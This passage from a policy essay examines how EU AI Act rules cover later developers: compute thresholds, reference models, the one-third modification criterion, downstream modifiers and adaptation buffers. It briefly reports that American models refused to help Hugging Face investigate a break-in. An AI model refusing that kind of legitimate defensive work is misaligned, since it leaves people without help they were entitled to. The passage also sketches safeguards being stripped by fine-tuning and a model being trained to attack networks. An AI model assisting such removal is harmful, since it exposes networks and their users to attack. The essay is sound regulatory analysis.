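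The provision is less useful to a rival. Under the Code, a developer is presumed to know enough about its own models and about any model for which it has everything needed for a full assessment, including the trained parameters. A competitor's closed model will almost never qualify, but an open-weight model with thorough documentation might, so the provision could help some developers who modify existing models.

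A mistake in the first assessment can spread to every model that relies on it. Models released before July 2025 can serve as references without a full assessment under the Code, but a developer cannot use one it has good reason to doubt. Two models with near-perfect benchmark scores can also still differ. If each model could serve as the reference for the next, five increases of 2 percentage points would add up to 10, even though each looked unimportant. Developers can avoid this accumulation by always comparing with the original reference.

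When a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or do the work it skipped. The best open-weight models have recently taken about that long to catch up with closed ones. The Code's other commitments require a signatory to act sooner on a risk it knows to be unacceptable, but without the outside evaluation it skipped, the developer might not know about the risk. A safer rule would immediately stop the developer from relying on the reference model for the hazard in question and allow six months only for the remaining paperwork. At least one outside team should also test each family of models for severe hazards with a method the developer did not design.

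### Why thresholds lose later developers

Duties only help if they apply to the right developers, and a fixed compute threshold covers fewer of them as training becomes more efficient. If the first developer used *C* operations, the threshold is *T*, and the number of operations needed halves every *h* months, a follower escapes after this many months:

t = h × log₂(C / T)

Suppose the first model took 8 × 10^25 operations to train and the number needed to match it halves every nine months, the historical rate for image recognition. Europe's threshold of 10^25 is an eighth of the first model's total, so a later developer could match the model without exceeding the threshold after three halvings, or 27 months. If the Commission raised the threshold to 4 × 10^25, that would take only one halving, or nine months. With a halving time of six months, the two periods would be 18 months and 6 months.

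Still, there are good reasons to raise the threshold. The experts who led the drafting of the Code say, in a statement Future of Life Institute publishes with it, that they assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would face the systemic-risk duties. They cite estimates that hundreds of models will pass 10^25 within a few years. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that, by April 2026, observers expected tens of models to pass the current threshold within months, and the Commission had not committed to a change. The same threshold can therefore cover too many harmless models and still miss a dangerous one that a later developer trained more efficiently.

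LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) names distillation and reinforcement learning as further problems for compute thresholds, and mentions rules that focus on the developer as an alternative. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal Commission note made reviewing the threshold a priority for 2026 but gave less priority to the criteria for systemic risk. If that is still the plan, the Commission may revise the threshold before it settles the criteria for the systemic risk that the threshold is supposed to indicate.

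The AI Act can exempt a later developer from its strictest duties even if the developer's model is above the threshold. These duties apply to models that match the most advanced ones, and a developer can ask for an exemption by showing that its model does not. In 2028, a company whose model only equals Mythos Preview could probably show this, though the model could still break into poorly defended networks. The Code's drafters wanted the Commission to enforce the duties only for risks specific to the frontier. That would let the Commission's small staff concentrate on new dangers, but it assumes that the old ones fade, which is more plausible for hacking than for biological weapons.

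The alternatives miss different developers:

| Basis of the threshold | Advantage | Later developers it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation | A developer can estimate it before training | Efficient followers, distillers and most modifiers |
| Measured capability | It tracks the danger itself | Developers who test badly or not at all |
| Company revenue or staff | Officials can check it easily, and start-ups avoid the burden | New or small companies with strong models |
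| Spending on AI research and computing | It covers a company's conduct whatever its training method | Followers who reach the capability cheaply |

Capability is the best basis for duties that concern a known hazard, but a developer has to test its model before it knows whether those duties apply. A regulator could solve this by requiring a few quick, automated tests for any model above a low compute threshold. A model that did well on them would face the full duties, whatever its size or its maker's revenue. If the threshold were 10^24, the follower in the example would stay covered for nearly five years. The regulator could still base costly company-wide duties, such as annual audits, on spending or revenue.

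### Developers who modify someone else's model

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) examines what rules should apply to downstream modifiers, defined broadly to include people who only build new tools around someone else's model. When the paper was written, Hugging Face reportedly hosted over 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of others.

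A modifier can remove safeguards, sometimes by accident. Williams and colleagues cite research in which further training on harmless, widely used data weakened a model's refusals. A modifier can also make a model more capable. In one study they describe, most of the techniques examined improved benchmark results more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have, and many improved them more than a twentyfold increase would have. Further training typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training. However, Williams and colleagues found few verifiable cases of modifiers causing concrete harm, possibly because investigators seldom know whether anyone had altered the model involved.

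They compare three approaches. The first puts duties directly on modifiers, who might have to register, update the model's documentation, test it again, repair its safeguards and report incidents. Regulators could then step in when a modification was dangerous, and well-meaning modifiers would know what to do. But there are thousands of modifiers, many of them very small. Some would give up, others would ignore the rules, and even a conscientious modifier may know too little about the original model to assess it properly.

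A government could instead make the original developer responsible for foreseeable modifications. Williams and colleagues suggest, for example, that the developer might have to test what further training could do to the model, vet customers who want to alter it, monitor what they do, and block further training that uses more than 10 per cent of the original computation. This keeps the number of regulated companies small, and several companies already take some of these steps. It works poorly for open weights, because the developer has no control after release. A 10 per cent limit would also allow modifications that use little computation, which most concern Williams and colleagues. They add that a company could set up a subsidiary to do training that the law forbids the parent company from doing.

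The remaining approach relies on voluntary guidance and existing liability law. Guidance can recommend that the original developer warn modifiers whose changes appear to have increased the risk, and that modifiers report incidents to the original developer. Under tort law, victims can sue a modifier who failed to take reasonable care, and the modifier could have to pay for the harm. Courts can apply this law to dangers that no regulator foresaw, and careful firms face no new paperwork. But victims may be unable to prove what a modifier did or that it caused the harm, and compensation comes only after the harm is done, which is too late if the harm is catastrophic.

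Williams and colleagues would start with guidance, have any rules for original developers cover foreseeable modifications, and add duties for modifiers only if modified models keep causing harm. In their sketch of those duties, the rules would apply only if the original model was already regulated. A modifier would then be covered if it had knowingly changed the safeguards significantly, or had other reasons to believe that its changes could make the risk unacceptable. Such reasons might include a warning from the original developer, much better performance in a dangerous field, or heavy use of computing power. The modifier would have to register and show either that the risk was still acceptable or that it had added enough protection.

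The main advantage of this approach is that it focuses on what a modification does. A criminal would not register, but an authority could act against an unregistered modifier without waiting for an attack. The condition that the original model must already be regulated is harder to defend. It exempts people who alter weak models, but also anyone who turns an unregulated model into a dangerous one.

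### The one-third criterion

The European Commission chose a simpler test. Its guidelines treat anyone who modifies a model as the provider of a new one, with duties of their own, if the modification uses more than one-third of the original model's training computation. The Commission says this will happen only in exceptional circumstances, so most people can build on existing models without these duties. A modifier who qualifies has to document only the changes and the new training data, but one who modifies a systemic-risk model must also assess and reduce its risks.

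Suppose a company trains an open-weight model with 3 × 10^25 operations. Somebody then spends 3 × 10^23 operations, 1 per cent as much, on removing its refusals and training it to attack company networks. The modification would have to be more than 33 times larger to meet the criterion of 10^25 operations. If the extra training helps as much as a fivefold increase in computation would have, the modified model attacks networks as well as a model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 operations. If 34 people in turn each added 3 × 10^23 operations, none of them would meet the criterion, though their combined total would exceed it.

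The guidelines are not legally binding, and the Commission says it will consider each case individually, so it might argue that a small modification had changed a model's risk enough to count. That would surprise modifiers who had relied on the published one-third criterion, and a court might sympathise with them. The Commission could instead keep that criterion for ordinary documentation and add a narrow rule for known hazards. Anyone who deliberately removes a model's safeguards, or trains it for a listed dangerous skill, would have to test the modified model before distributing it, however little computing power the change took.

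### Developers outside the law's reach

The main objection to all these duties is that they may not apply to the most worrying developers. A foreign company can refuse to cooperate, a small group can stay below every threshold, and nobody can recall open weights that people have already downloaded.

The AI Act can reach foreign developers because it covers any company that places a model on the European market, and its concessions to open-source developers do not extend to systemic-risk models. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that the Commission's requests for information in late August went to Chinese companies too, and that officials were reviewing replies from more than 30 companies about safety and security. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* says instead that the requests to more than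 30 companies concerned training data and copyright, and that the Commission did not name the companies it asked about safety. It is therefore unclear whether any Chinese developer had to answer questions about dangerous capabilities.

A law that covers only some developers can still help a good deal, depending on which ones it leaves out. If twenty developers each have an independent 5 per cent chance of missing a hazard, and a law cuts that to 1 per cent for fifteen of them, the chance of at least one miss falls from 64 to 33 per cent. But if the five it leaves out are careless, with a 20 per cent chance each, the law reduces the overall chance only from 85 to 72 per cent.

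The law could extend to websites that host models, and Williams and colleagues recommend research on whether it should. A host could require a hazard test before it distributes a very capable model. A determined developer could still publish the file elsewhere, but the requirement would catch developers who had not thought to test.

### Using the delay to build defences

Another reply to the objection accepts that a dangerous capability will eventually spread, but holds that rules are still useful because they buy time for defence. Helen Toner calls the period between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". In a 2025 essay, she argued that governments should use this period to make society more resilient instead of trying to keep the capability scarce forever.

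*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a 2024 paper by Jamie Bernardi and co-authors, defines adaptation as reducing the harm that follows when a given capability has spread to a given extent. Society can make harmful use less likely, defend against it when it happens, or limit the damage afterwards. For cyberattacks, this could mean penalizing attackers, fixing vulnerable software, and keeping backups that let a hospital reopen quickly.

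Project Glasswing is a practical attempt to create such a buffer. The Code of Practice encourages similar measures, since its examples of safeguards include vetting users and delaying the release of a model's parameters.

Duties lengthen the buffer only if they slow down the fastest developer the law doesn't cover. Better security makes theft harder, and limits on access can make distillation harder. Delaying the release of open weights holds back everyone who would have started from them. None of these measures slows a well-funded foreign company that trains its own model from scratch, although that company may benefit from what the leaders publish about hazards and safeguards.

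Even a buffer of several months may be too short. Suppose a developer not covered by the rules will match a new hacking skill in six months. If the first developer takes one month to confirm the skill and tell an authority, software makers take two months to find and repair the flaws, and hospitals take four months to install the repairs, the hospitals will be protected a month too late. Earlier warning or faster installation would close that gap. A reporting duty that saves three weeks can therefore be worth as much as a rule that delays a rival by three weeks, and it may be easier to enforce.

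Biology is the hardest case for this approach. Governments can improve DNA screening, stockpile protective equipment and prepare to make vaccines, but these measures take much longer than patching software, and some biological agents may never have a remedy. For biological capabilities, time to adapt is a weak reason to accept an open release, and preventing the release matters more.

Restrictions also keep useful tools from defenders who are not among the chosen partners, as Hugging Face found when American models refused to help it investigate a break-in. And if a government restricts a model for six months without paying for repairs, it delays the danger without reducing it.

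### What international testing offers

International testing can reach some developers that no single law covers, but only through persuasion. The main international body is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026) lists its members as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not on the list, although Chinese companies make some of the strongest open-weight models.

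Members coordinate their testing methods but have no common power to make a developer submit a model. Christoph argues that a common approach could spread anyway, because a company that has to document its tests for Europe would save money if other countries accepted the same documents. He concedes that this is more likely in countries that import AI than in those with industrial ambitions of their own, which may prefer to build up domestic testing even if it costs more. The later developers of most concern are mainly in countries with such ambitions.

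The network's findings can gain some legal force in Europe. The Code requires signatories to consider relevant information from initiatives that the AI Office has endorsed for this purpose, and it lists the network of AI safety institutes as an example. If the AI Office endorsed the network, every signatory, including those based outside the EU, would have to consider any warning the network published when identifying its model's risks.

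Members can at least make the check easy for developers in countries outside the network. The network could publish a few safe, ready-to-run tests for known hazards, with instructions for containing them and the score at which a developer should seek help. A company could then test its model before release without showing it to a foreign government.
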